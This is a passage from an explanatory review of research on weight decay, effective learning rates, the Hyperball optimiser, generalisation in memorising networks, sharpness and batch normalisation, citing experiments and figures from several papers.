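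They then trained without decay and set the learning rate at each step to reproduce the effective learning rate of each run with decay. The schedules were unusual, but the loss followed the curves from the runs with decay throughout. When they matched η/‖w‖², the formula for plain gradient descent, instead of η/‖w‖, training diverged very early. An ordinary L2 penalty also produced the advantage of decay, so the advantage did not depend on decoupling. Decay brought a similar improvement under SGD with momentum.

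The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. Language models usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 bits of a number's fraction instead of 23, and in that format the runs with matched effective learning rates diverged partway through. D'Angelo and colleagues saw the same problem in ordinary runs with a learning rate of 0.001 and passages of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Without weight decay, 32-bit training was stable, but all three bfloat16 runs diverged late in training and never recovered. Weight decay prevented the divergence, as did lowering the learning rate to 0.0006, though the lower rate slowed training.

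Rounding is a likely cause. Near 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Near 0.1 they are about 0.0005 apart, so the same update changes the weight. A learning-rate schedule can therefore reproduce weight decay's effect on the loss, but it still lets the weights grow into the range where low-precision arithmetic rounds away small updates.

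### ELR collapse: 26 matched comparisons

In August 2026 Liu and colleagues found that loss curves from very different runs fall onto a single curve when their effective learning rates (ELRs) match. They called this ELR collapse.

Liu and colleagues used no weight decay in their main experiment. After the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero, they branched each run into several copies. In the reference copy, the learning rate stayed constant and then fell. In the other copies it rose, fell or oscillated, and after every step they rescaled these copies' weight matrices so that η/‖w‖, the ratio of learning rate to norm, stayed equal to the reference value. For example, if the reference has a learning rate of 0.001 and a matrix of norm 100, the same matrix must have norm 200 in a copy with a learning rate of 0.002.

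The copies shared their starting weights and data order. The table gives their mismatch in nine settings, measured as the average absolute difference between their smoothed training-loss curves after the warm-up. Llama and Qwen3 are families of openly available language models, and FineWeb, C4 and OpenWebText are collections of web text. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Signum moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of the averaged gradient.

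| Model and data | Optimiser | Rising | Falling | Oscillating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 124M weights, FineWeb | AdamW | 0.0018 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3 mixture-of-experts, 586M, FineWeb | AdamW | 0.0030 | 0.0041 | 0.0033 |
| Llama, 1.07B, FineWeb | AdamW | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | not run |
| Qwen3, 145M, FineWeb | AdamW | 0.0012 | 0.0019 | 0.0027 |
| Model with mostly linear attention, 127M, FineWeb | AdamW | 0.0009 | 0.0017 | 0.0032 |
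| Qwen3, 145M, C4 | AdamW | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0025 |
| Qwen3, 145M, OpenWebText | AdamW | 0.0035 | 0.0034 | 0.0035 |
| Llama, 124M, FineWeb | Signum | 0.0048 | 0.0016 | 0.0049 |
| Llama, 124M, FineWeb | Muon | 0.0013 | 0.0018 | 0.0025 |

The median of the 26 differences is 0.0025, and all are below 0.005. For comparison, repeating the 124-million-weight Llama run with different starting weights changed the loss by 0.011 on average, and shuffling the data differently changed it by 0.016. At a given effective learning rate, the combination of learning rate and norm therefore mattered less than the random seed. The result also held for a small image transformer trained on ImageNet, with differences of about 0.003.

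Removing the normalisation of the query and key vectors made the match worse, raising the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Fixing the gains of the remaining RMSNorm layers as well raised it to 0.0184, more than a change of seed produces, even though fixed gains bring the model closer to exact scale invariance. In the image transformer, the differences rose in the same order, from 0.0032 to 0.0039 to 0.0065.

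The difference was also larger when the changes were faster. When the learning rate and the norm oscillated together through 2 cycles over the run, the difference was 0.0028, and with 32 cycles it was 0.0075. The loss then oscillated around the reference curve at the imposed frequency without drifting away from it. Liu and colleagues suspect that some part of the network needs time to compensate for changes in the weight scale.

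### Replacing weight decay by the learning rate alone

Forcing the norms to follow a schedule is artificial, so Liu and colleagues also ran a test like D'Angelo and colleagues'. They trained the 124-million-weight Llama without weight decay, let its norms grow freely and changed only the learning rate to match a run with λ = 0.1. The two runs' losses differed by 0.0048 on average. Because the undecayed weights kept growing, the learning rate had to climb to about 0.04 before its final decline. In the reverse test, a run with decay reproduced the loss curve of a run without it. With the RMSNorm gains fixed, the differences rose to around 0.01 in both directions.

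They also tested whether the effective learning rate could predict the loss of runs that control the weight norm with Hyperball. They used a formula that predicts a loss curve from a learning-rate schedule, and fitted its seven constants to four runs without Hyperball. On two Hyperball runs, the formula's typical error was 0.021 with effective learning rates and 0.251 with ordinary ones. The gap is partly due to units, because Hyperball's learning rate is a step relative to the weight norm while AdamW's is a step per weight, so a formula fitted to one is unlikely to work for the other. Four held-out runs without Hyperball give a fairer comparison, and on those the effective learning rate reduced the typical error from 0.024 to 0.013.

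These results all concern the loss, which averages over all the model's predictions. Two models with the same loss can still differ in which predictions they get right, what features they have learned and how they perform on later tasks, so Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss.

### Hyperball: a fixed norm and a fixed update length

Hyperball removes weight decay and the growth it counteracts at the same time. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, designed it as a wrapper around an existing optimiser such as Adam or Muon. Let R be the norm of a weight matrix W at the start of training, and let u be the update that the optimiser proposes. Each step is

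W ← R · N(W − ηR · N(u))

where N(·) divides a matrix by its norm. The inner part takes a step of length ηR in the proposed direction, and the outer part rescales the result to norm R.

For example, let W have the entries 3 and 4, so R = 5, and let u point along (0.8, −0.6) with η = 0.1. The step has length 0.5 and moves W to (2.6, 4.3), whose norm is 5.025. Rescaling to norm 5 gives (2.59, 4.28). The weights have turned by about 0.1 radians, which equals the learning rate. For small steps, η is the angular step throughout training when the update is perpendicular to the weights. With weight decay, the angular step also depends on how far the norm has moved towards equilibrium.

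Wen and colleagues apply the rule to the attention and feed-forward matrices. They train embeddings and gains with ordinary Adam, because the scale of these parameters can matter.

Fixing the norm need not reduce what the network can compute. Suppose a matrix W multiplies the output of an RMSNorm layer with a trainable gain γ. Multiplying W by a positive number c and dividing γ by c leaves their product unchanged, so the gain can supply whatever scale the fixed matrix lacks. This might also explain why trainable gains improved the match between Liu and colleagues' runs. A gain could drift to offset a rescaled matrix, but it would lag behind a fast oscillation. This conjecture is untested.

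Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW runs of different lengths and used it to estimate how many more tokens AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss. For models with 1.2 billion weights, AdamW would have needed about 10% more tokens to match Muon with weight decay, and 20% to 30% more to match Muon with Hyperball. Hyperball's advantage grew with the length of training.

In a model with 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball reached a final loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but this comparison changed the optimiser as well as the norm control, and Wen and colleagues chose the settings of both runs by hand. On a public benchmark that counts the steps needed to reach a fixed loss, Adam with Hyperball took 4,875 steps and AdamW took 5,625. Muon took 3,325 steps with either Hyperball or tuned weight decay, and its final losses were 3.2782 and 3.2790 respectively.

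Hyperball also made the learning rate easier to tune. As the number of layers grew from 4 to 512, or the width from 128 to 2,048, the best learning rate varied by a factor of at most about 1.4 under Hyperball, compared with 2 to 4 under weight decay.

### Turning one kind of run into the other

Hyperball's advantage could come from holding the norm fixed or from the schedule of angular steps that a fixed norm produces. Its loss typically starts out higher than ordinary Muon's and later falls below it.

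One possible reason is that Hyperball discards the part of each update that points along the weights, which changes only their length. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an exact formula for the angular step that includes the angle between the weights and the update. The angle changed quickly at the start of training and then settled, after which it had little effect on the angular step. Under a constant learning rate, the effective learning rate of Muon with decay fell rapidly as its weights grew, while Hyperball's stayed nearly constant.

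They then changed only the learning rate at each step, giving each optimiser the other's effective learning rate. This largely swapped the validation losses of Muon with weight decay and Muon with Hyperball. In their settings, most of the difference therefore came from step sizes, and little from better update directions. The tests covered only ordinary dense language models and the Muon family of optimisers.

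Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, worked out the conversion exactly. If a Muon run has learning rate η, update u, decay coefficient λ and weight norm s, the equivalent Hyperball learning rate is

η_H = η‖u‖ / ((1 − ηλ)s)

For η = 0.01, λ = 0.1, ‖u‖ = 20 and s = 40, this gives 0.005. A Hyperball run holds its norm fixed, so s does not occur in it, but s can be calculated with the formula for how the norm changes at each step. The run can therefore reproduce a Muon run that nobody has trained, whereas Liu and colleagues had to train their reference run first. Because gradients shrink as weights grow, the method also rescales each gradient before adding it to the momentum.

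Yuan and colleagues tested the conversion on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, both in its ordinary form and with extra normalisation layers that made it exactly scale-invariant. In both directions, the converted run followed its target throughout training, and in the ordinary model the final losses differed by at most 0.000345. The conversion also worked in a model with 500 million weights trained on 70 billion tokens.

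For the ordinary version, the close match is weaker evidence about the effective learning rate than it looks, because the method scales the weights to the norm they would have in the target run before computing each gradient. It therefore copies the target's weight scale as well as its effective learning rate, which almost guarantees a close match. The learning-rate-only tests of Liu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues are better evidence on whether the scale itself matters.

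The conversion also exposed a flaw in common comparisons, which is that optimisers given the same learning-rate schedule can have different effective schedules. Yuan and colleagues ended both optimisers' schedules at a tenth of their peak learning rates, which they tuned separately. Hyperball's effective learning rate also ended at a tenth of its peak. Muon's ended at 0.047 of its peak on average, because Muon's effective rate also depends on how the sizes of the weights and updates change. Both runs finished with a validation loss of 3.238.

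When Yuan and colleagues lowered Hyperball's final ratio to 0.047 and retuned its peak, it reached 3.221. Muon also reached 3.221 when it copied the effective schedule of this Hyperball run. The equal nominal schedules had therefore hidden a difference of 0.017, and the better result came from the schedule, since Muon could reach it without a fixed norm. Matching only the final ratio did not make the two optimisers perform equally, because the rest of their effective schedules still differed. All the GPT-2 runs used a single seed.

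### Weight decay for only part of training

If weight decay affects training through the effective learning rate, its influence should continue after decay stops, because the weights stay smaller for a while. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (November 2026) found a case of this in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*. They trained a transformer with 1.4 billion weights for 28,000 steps with Muon and applied weight decay of λ = 0.15 only for the first 44% of training. They had chosen this schedule on a model with 162 million weights and did not retune it for the larger one.

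When decay ended, the model's validation loss was 0.26 nats higher than that of a model trained without decay. (A nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms.) The model overtook the undecayed one 73% of the way through training. Its final loss was 0.0275 nats lower than the undecayed model's and 0.0264 nats lower than that of the best constant decay tested.

When decay stopped, the weight norms were 12% to 16% of those in the model trained without decay, and by the end of training they were 60% to 66%. Muon's updates have nearly the same length regardless of the weights' size, so smaller weights changed direction more at each step.

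The norms converge slowly because, if updates are perpendicular to the weights, each update adds the same amount to the squared weight norm in both runs. If that amount is 1, and the squared norm is 1,000 in the undecayed run and 400 in the other when decay stops, the smaller weights then turn √(1,000/400) ≈ 1.6 times as far per step. After 3,000 more steps the squared norms are 4,000 and 3,400, and the ratio is about 1.08. The gap is still 600 but is a smaller part of the total. In the 162-million-weight model, Arefin and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.6 to 1.8 shortly after decay ended and about 1.1 some 2,400 steps later.

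To test whether these larger steps caused the gain, they recorded the size of the angular steps in runs of the 162-million-weight model with and without decay. Decay over the first 320 of 3,200 steps had lowered the final loss by 0.0171. They then used a variant of Hyperball to train new models with fixed norms, whose angular steps followed one recording or the other. In all three seeds, the steps from the decayed run gave a final loss 0.022 to 0.023 lower than the steps from the run without decay, a slightly larger gain than decay itself had produced.

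They next swapped the recordings at step 320. Models that followed the undecayed run's steps at first and the decayed run's steps afterwards kept 0.0181 of the 0.0221 gain. Replaying the decayed run's early steps and then continuing with ordinary Muon improved the loss by only 0.0003. Most of the benefit therefore came from the steps taken after weight decay had ended.

Another test used ordinary Muon and changed the norms once, when weight decay ended. Giving the undecayed model the smaller norms of the decayed one recovered 96% of the gain from decay at 162 million weights and 91% at 405 million. Giving the decayed model the larger norms removed 97% and 71% of the gain, respectively. Because the models are not scale-invariant, these resets changed the models' outputs as well as the later training steps. Shrinking the undecayed model's weights raised its loss by 0.062 nats at the smaller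 size and 0.174 at the larger when it was next checked, and the benefit appeared only with further training.

Arefin and colleagues also lowered the norms with an early penalty on the overlap between the columns of certain weight matrices. This penalty restricts the structure of the matrices and has no obvious connection to step sizes. They split its gradient into a part that changes the norm of the matrix and a part that changes its direction, and applied each part after the Muon update. The norm part alone did as well as the full penalty, and the direction part alone did almost nothing. Neither part reproduced the gain when added to the gradient before Muon orthogonalised it, so the evidence that the penalty works through the norm is incomplete.

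### Why one schedule beats another

None of these substitutions explains why some schedules of effective learning rates give a lower loss than others. A larger effective learning rate does not always lower the loss. Arefin and colleagues applied the same decay over the same number of steps at different times. Early windows lowered the final loss, while a window that began at 60% of training raised it. Continuing with weaker decay after an early window kept the steps larger but reduced the improvement from 0.0171 to 0.0071. Among schedules that shrank the initial weights by about the same total factor, the improvement more than doubled when the decay was weaker and spread over 3,564 steps instead of 700.

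The best available account is a loss formula fitted by Liu and colleagues, which separates progress from noise. The progress term falls as the effective learning rates add up over training. The noise term grows with the square of each effective learning rate and fades as training continues. Weight decay keeps the effective learning rate high, so the network makes more progress, but the extra noise hides that progress in the loss until the effective learning rate falls and the noise fades.

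This account predicts that weight decay helps only if the final decline of the learning rate lasts long enough. Liu and colleagues tested this in a 135-million-weight Llama. The run with λ = 0.1 did worse than the run without decay when the learning rate declined over the last 10% of training, but better when it declined over the last 30%. D'Angelo and colleagues had found something similar by taking models from the middle of training and continuing with a tiny learning rate. Models trained with decay could start this phase with a higher loss than models trained without it and still end with a lower one.

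The 1.4-billion-weight run of Arefin and colleagues also fits this account. Its nominal learning rate stayed constant until 90% of training, when the run was already ahead. But its weights grew quickly once weight decay ended, so its effective learning rate was falling long before that point.

Liu and colleagues also used the account to design a schedule. They kept the norm close to that of a run with λ = 0.3 early in training, then let it grow faster late in training, which lowered the effective learning rate sooner. The final loss was lower than with λ = 0.3, although the weights ended up larger. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that weight decay is useful because it makes the final norm small.

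The account still gives no way to choose the best schedule in advance. Liu and colleagues describe theirs as a rule of thumb, and Xiao and colleagues found that cutting Hyperball's learning rate more aggressively sped up early training but could leave the model well behind later. The best schedule can also depend on when the models are compared. In the 405-million-weight model, decay that began at 20% of training did better at the final step, while decay from the start did better when both models had trained for the same number of steps after decay ended.

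A weight-decay schedule that lowers the loss may barely improve accuracy on actual tasks. Arefin and colleagues tested their models on five sets of questions without further training. At 1.4 billion weights, applying decay over the first 10% of training gave a loss about 0.03 nats lower than constant decay of 0.01, but average accuracy was 59.05% against 58.94%. Accuracy was 1.1 points higher on completing everyday passages and 1.5 points lower on easy science questions. The 405-million-weight models also scored almost the same on average. Arefin and colleagues see no clear advantage for early decay over constant decay at either size, but at 3.4 billion weights early decay gave higher mean accuracy than every schedule they compared it with.

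## Image-classifier experiments: memorisation, gradient noise and flatness

The language models in the substitution experiments had almost no generalisation gap. Image classifiers usually have a large one, because they train on the same images for dozens or hundreds of epochs. If weight decay and dropout work by limiting capacity, the effect should be easiest to find in image classifiers.

### Networks that memorise random labels

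In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of every training image with a random one. These labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising the images one by one, which a low-capacity network should fail to do.

A small version of the Inception classifier, with 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels. It scored about 10% on new images, the same as guessing among ten classes. Training used the same learning-rate schedule as with true labels and took only a small constant factor longer. The network also memorised the labels without its batch normalisation layers, and it could fit images made of random pixels.

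Those runs used no weight decay or dropout. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues switched the usual regularisers on and off in a larger Inception network. One of these was data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as crops.

| Labels | Data augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | yes | 92.2 | 77.8 |
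| True | yes | no | no | 92.3 | 73.0 |
| True | no | no | yes | 90.6 | 67.2 |
| True | no | no | no | 99.5 | 59.8 |
| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.2 | 0.1 |
| Random | no | no | yes | 87.8 | 0.1 |
| Random | no | no | no | 95.2 | 0.1 |

With true labels, weight decay lowered training accuracy by 9 points and raised test accuracy by 7. Even with decay, the network memorised about 1.1 million random labels. Data augmentation alone raised test accuracy much more than decay alone.

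In seven comparisons on CIFAR-10, weight decay changed test accuracy by −0.3 to +1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisers help but are unlikely to be the main reason networks generalise.

One exception is that, with weight decay, a small AlexNet failed to converge on random labels, while Inception and fully connected networks still memorised them. This AlexNet had no batch normalisation, so decay may have restricted what it could fit. However, the fully connected networks had no batch normalisation either, and optimisation problems can also prevent convergence.

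### What random labels refute about capacity

If a set of networks can fit random labels perfectly, its Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum, and the norm-based bounds that rely on this measure, as several do, allow any error. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input values each. For their 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 values each, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

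Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the random-label results undermine a possible defence of the classical view, namely that an architecture's effective capacity is low because training reaches only a small part of what it can represent. Their reason is that the same training procedure also reaches functions that fit noise.

They add that the results do not disprove the classical theory. Its theorems guarantee good generalisation for every possible source of data if either the set of functions is simple or the algorithm gives up some fit in exchange for simplicity. A network that fits noisy data perfectly meets neither condition, so the theorems do not apply to it, but it may still generalise well on a particular kind of data.

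A simple case shows why no such guarantee is possible. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, in both the training set and new data. A network that fits every training label has zero training error but at least 10% error on new data, so the gap is at least 10 percentage points, however many training examples there are.

This objection does not rule out bounds that depend on the particular solution, such as those that divide the norm by the margin, since random labels may require larger weights than true ones. Weight decay could then help by favouring some perfect fits over others, but the evidence that a small norm identifies the good ones is weak. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a kernel method, a linear model on transformed inputs, and took the solution of smallest norm. Preprocessing the images raised that norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error,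 from 1.2% to 0.6%. The comparison is loose because changing the inputs changes the scale of the norm. More generally, Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the low norm of an individual solution to good generalisation, and they think that calling such a solution "simple" hides the lack of one.

### Equal weight norms, different test error

D'Angelo and colleagues tested directly how much the final weight norm matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.01 and learning rates of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.25. After 250 epochs they set the learning rate to 0.001 in every run and trained for another 250. The three runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same value of the objective that weight decay is supposed to minimise. Only the runs that started with a large learning rate reached the lowest test errors.

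This rules out the final norm as the explanation for that network. It is weaker evidence about networks in general, because a ResNet-18 has batch normalisation after its convolutional layers, so the norm of those layers' weights does not restrict the function the network can compute.

D'Angelo and colleagues then trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, over a grid of learning rates and decay coefficients. Runs with the same product ηλ had similar test error, which was lowest when ηλ was about 0.005 and rose on either side. This product also sets the angular step in the proofs for normalised layers, but those proofs do not explain why one angular step should lead to better generalisation than another.

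### Gradient noise and the Jacobian norm

D'Angelo and colleagues propose that the missing step in the explanation is gradient noise, the difference between the gradient on a mini-batch and the gradient on the full training set. An example's gradient is how much the loss changes with the output multiplied by how much the output changes with the weights. With two classes, the first of these factors is the distance between the predicted probability and the label. It is 0.4 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, and 0.001 if that probability is 0.999.

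Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs. Its predictions become more confident, the first factor shrinks towards zero for every image, and the gradient noise disappears. Weight decay prevents this growth. Combined with a large learning rate, it keeps the training loss above zero, and the noise continues.

The noise is strongest where the outputs are most sensitive to the weights, so it should push training towards less sensitive solutions. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the average prediction of the noisy network approaches that of a network minimising

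L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J(w)‖²

where σ is the typical size of the first factor. J is the Jacobian, the set of derivatives of the output with respect to every weight, and ‖J‖² is the sum of their squares, averaged over the training images. For the single unit used earlier, with an input of 1, a = 4 and w = 1, the derivatives are 1 and 4 and their squares add up to 17. The balanced unit with a = w = 2 has a sum of 8, so this penalty prefers it, as the L2 penalty does.

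On Tiny ImageNet, a larger ηλ gave a higher training loss, more noise and a smaller Jacobian norm, as the conjecture predicts. D'Angelo and colleagues measured the Jacobian on a running average of the weights, because noise dominates any single snapshot. As ηλ increased, test error fell and then rose, even though the Jacobian norm kept falling.

The conjecture has no proof, and its derivation is rough. It treats the noise as Gaussian and assumes that the first factor has about the same size for every image. The second assumption fits badly with a classifier that is sure about most images and wrong about a few, although D'Angelo and colleagues ran experiments to check it. A bigger problem for the conjecture is that the ranking of Jacobian norms across learning rates reversed when they lowered the learning rate at the end of training instead of averaging the weights. They suggest this happened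 because the noise changes as the learning rate falls. In normalised layers, the Jacobian also shrinks when the weights are simply scaled up, so its raw norm partly reflects the scale of the weights.

### Sharpness and the edge of stability

The Jacobian norm is closely related to sharpness, the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction. When the loss is half the squared error on one example that the network fits exactly, the two are equal, so the unbalanced unit has a sharpness of 17 and the balanced one 8. Researchers have long suspected that flat solutions generalise better, because a small shift in the loss surface between training data and new data raises the loss less there.

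Sharpness also determines whether gradient descent is stable. Suppose the loss is ½sw², with sharpness s. The gradient is sw, so each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1 and s = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight jumps across the minimum but lands closer to it. With s = 25, the factor is −1.5, and every jump lands farther away. Gradient descent converges only if s is below 2/η, which is 20 here.

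*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that under gradient descent on the full training set, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. Training usually does not diverge in this state, called the edge of stability, even though sharpness above 2/η could be expected to cause divergence. The loss goes up and down over short periods but still falls over longer ones. When the learning rate drops, sharpness climbs again until it reaches the new limit. A large learning rate therefore implicitly constrains sharpness.

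### How normalisation and weight decay favour flat solutions

Raw sharpness says little about a normalised network, because it depends on the scale of the weights. The toy loss x²/(x² + y²) has its minimum wherever x = 0. At (0, 1) its sharpness is 2, and at (0, 2) it is 0.5, although both points represent the same function. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, therefore measure spherical sharpness, S, which is the sharpness after rescaling the weights to norm 1. The raw sharpness is S/‖w‖², so the stability limit becomes

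S ≤ 2‖w‖²/η

The right-hand side is 2 divided by the effective learning rate. As the weights shrink, the limit on S gets tighter. Lyu and colleagues proved that weight decay uses this limit to move gradient descent towards flatter solutions:

1. Near a minimum the weights shrink, as in Li and Arora's linear example, and the effective learning rate rises.
2. When it reaches 2/S, the weights start to jump from one side of the valley to the other along its steepest direction.
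3. The jumps produce larger gradients, which lengthen the weights again. The effective learning rate falls, the jumps die down, and the cycle restarts.
4. Each pair of jumps also moves the weights slightly along the floor of the valley, towards smaller S.

Averaged over many cycles, training follows a smooth path along which the spherical sharpness S decreases. Each step advances ηλ along this path, so the process again takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. By the paper's formula, S can fall by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4 in 1/(ηλ) steps.

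For linear regression with batch normalisation and more input features than examples, the proof shows that the path ends at the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients. As λ approaches zero, an L2 penalty on ordinary linear regression selects the same function. With batch normalisation, the penalty cannot favour any function. The selection comes entirely from unstable steps of finite size, and it disappears when the steps are infinitely small.

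The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It covers only gradient descent on the full training set, without mini-batch noise, and requires ηλ to be very small. The loss must be invariant to the scale of all the weights, which holds for standard networks only after small changes, and it must be smooth, which excludes ReLUs. The minima must form a smooth, continuous valley with a single steepest direction at each point, and the weights must already be close to this valley.

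To test the prediction, Lyu and colleagues trained a VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10, after modifying it to be smooth and fully scale-invariant. It fitted all the training images after about 680 steps, with a test accuracy of 69.1%. Over roughly the next 47,000 steps, the spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy climbed to 84.3%. Test accuracy stayed at 66.4% without weight decay and was 56.8% without batch normalisation.

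Both ingredients were clearly necessary in this network. But 12.3 of the 15.2 points came after training became unstable, and the theorem's small, regular oscillations may not describe that phase. The link between lower sharpness and higher accuracy is also only a correlation, because no run changed sharpness alone.

### Dropout, flat solutions and aligned units

In *Implicit regularization of dropout*, Zhongwang Zhang and Zhi-Qin John Xu nearly matched dropout with a deterministic penalty. In one test, they trained two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units on only 1,000 handwritten digits. Test accuracy was 79% with neither technique and over 88% with dropout or the penalty. The penalty term ended at almost the same value in the dropout runs as in the penalty runs. The noise around dropout's average effect seems to have contributed little in this small setting.

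Zhang and Xu measured flatness by moving the weights of a trained network in a random direction. The loss rose more slowly in networks trained with dropout. A second penalty, proportional to the learning rate and the squared gradient, comes from taking steps of finite size and directly favours flat regions. In their experiments, however, the averaged penalty, which does not depend on the learning rate, accounted for more of the gain in flatness and accuracy.

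They also found that dropout makes the incoming weights of many hidden units line up along a few directions, which they call condensation. A likely reason is that the penalty adds up the squares of the units' contributions to the output on each example. Suppose two units must produce a total of 4 on one image and 2 on another. If each unit handles one image alone, the squares add up to 16 + 4 = 20. If both contribute equally to both images, the total is 8 + 2 = 10. To contribute equally on every image, the units must compute the same thing. A network with many aligned units is equivalent to a narrower one, so dropout restricts the function in this sense, although no rule limits the network's weights.

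Dropout's link to generalisation is less secure than its link to flatness. The theory covers dropout in the last hidden layer with squared error and one output, and the experiments that replace dropout with its penalties use very small training sets. These networks had no normalisation, so their measured flatness depends on how each unit's strength is split between its incoming and outgoing weights. For example, the unit with a sharpness of 17 computes the same function as its balanced counterpart, which has a different sharpness.

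### The dispute over covariate shift

Ioffe and Szegedy originally proposed that batch normalisation works by steadying the distribution of each layer's inputs. To test this, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, 2018) trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and disrupted those distributions by adding random noise after every batch normalisation layer. They drew the noise from a new distribution at every step, with a non-zero mean and a changing variance.

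Adding noise to a network with batch normalisation made the inputs to its layers less stable than in a network with no normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the unnormalised one. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalised network from training.

They also measured covariate shift in a way more relevant to optimisation, by comparing each layer's gradient before and after an update to all the layers below it. If batch normalisation reduced the shift, the two gradients should have been more alike. Instead, they differed about as much as they did without batch normalisation, or more. In a 25-layer linear network, the update barely changed the gradients when there was no batch normalisation, but with batch normalisation the two gradients were almost uncorrelated.

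Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. They found that, along the gradient direction, the loss varied much less with batch normalisation and the gradient was up to nearly 100 times more stable, so it remains useful over longer steps. Normalising by other measures of size, such as the largest activation, worked about as well, even though it made the input distributions less stable.

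The noise experiment is strong evidence against the original explanation, at least if covariate shift means a change in the mean and variance of a layer's inputs. The smoothness explanation is still disputed. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) cites a later analysis of second derivatives, which found that batch normalisation does not necessarily make the loss smooth.

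### Batch normalisation and the memorisation of outliers

Doan and colleagues tested how batch normalisation affects a network's fit to unusual training examples. They mislabelled 5% to 30% of the images in four datasets and trained five kinds of convolutional network with and without batch normalisation. The networks with batch normalisation fitted more of the wrong labels, and fitted them sooner. They also fitted images from a different dataset better, by around 3 points.

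This memorisation made the networks leak more about their training data. In a membership-inference attack, an attacker tries to tell whether a given image was in the training set. A common score for the attack is the chance that it ranks a random training image above a random unused one, so guessing scores 50%. With batch normalisation, the score was at least 3 to 4 percentage points higher when 1% to 5% of the images were outliers, about 5 points higher when labels were wrong, and at least 1 point higher on clean data.

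Doan and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with Adam at a fixed learning rate of 0.0001, without data augmentation or dropout. Batch normalisation speeds up all learning, so the networks without it might have been undertrained. The researchers therefore also compared networks at the same number of steps, the same test loss and the same accuracy, and the networks with batch normalisation still memorised more.

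Their explanation concerns the margin of an outlier, meaning how strongly the network favours the label given in training. Take one unit whose summed input for the outlier lies t standard deviations from the batch mean, in a batch of B images, and assume that the network already classifies the other images well. Relative to a network without batch normalisation, one step of gradient descent raises the outlier's margin by a factor of about

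(γ/σ)² · (1 − (1 + t²)/B)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's summed inputs and γ is its learned scale. The ratio γ/σ enters twice because it multiplies both the gradient that reaches the weights and the effect of the new weights on the output. The last factor appears because the outlier shifts the batch mean and variance against itself. With γ/σ = 2, t = 5 and B = 256, the margin grows about 3.2 times as fast.

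Outliers also raise γ/σ. The gradient for γ comes mainly from badly fitted images far from the mean, while ordinary images determine most of σ. An outlier five standard deviations from the mean contributes only about 10% of the variance in a batch of 256. Outliers therefore increase γ, which speeds up their memorisation until the network fits them.

The experiments do not fully test this mechanism. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size, which should remove one of the two factors of γ/σ. The ratio also depends on the scale of the weights, as Doan and colleagues acknowledge. Their penalty on log (γ/σ)² cut accuracy on mislabelled images from about 100% to near zero, with little loss on the others. That supports a role for γ/σ, but larger weights also lower the penalty because they increase σ. They would leave the output unchanged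 but reduce the effective learning rate, and slower training could account for some of the result.

Gamma decay, the penalty on γ that batch noise implies, should discourage this growth, but the penalty may be too weak to prevent it. At the batch size of 256 used here, its coefficient for a linear unit is only about 0.006. Doan and colleagues also found that group, instance and layer normalisation increased memorisation in ResNets. None of these uses batch statistics, so batch noise is not the cause of the increase there.

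A network can memorise more outliers without generalising worse. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, using four random starts for each. Both versions fitted more than 99.9% of the training images, but test accuracy was 86.0% with batch normalisation and 79.4% without. They tuned the two versions separately, and the one with batch normalisation used a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of normalisation itself from that of the larger steps it allows.

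## Removal experiments: networks without normalisation layers

Comparing networks with and without normalisation shows how much accuracy the layers add, but not which of their effects adds it. Some researchers have therefore deleted the layers and added substitutes until training worked as well as before. Others have trained a network with the layers and then deleted them, to test whether the finished network still works without them.

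### Substitutes for batch normalisation

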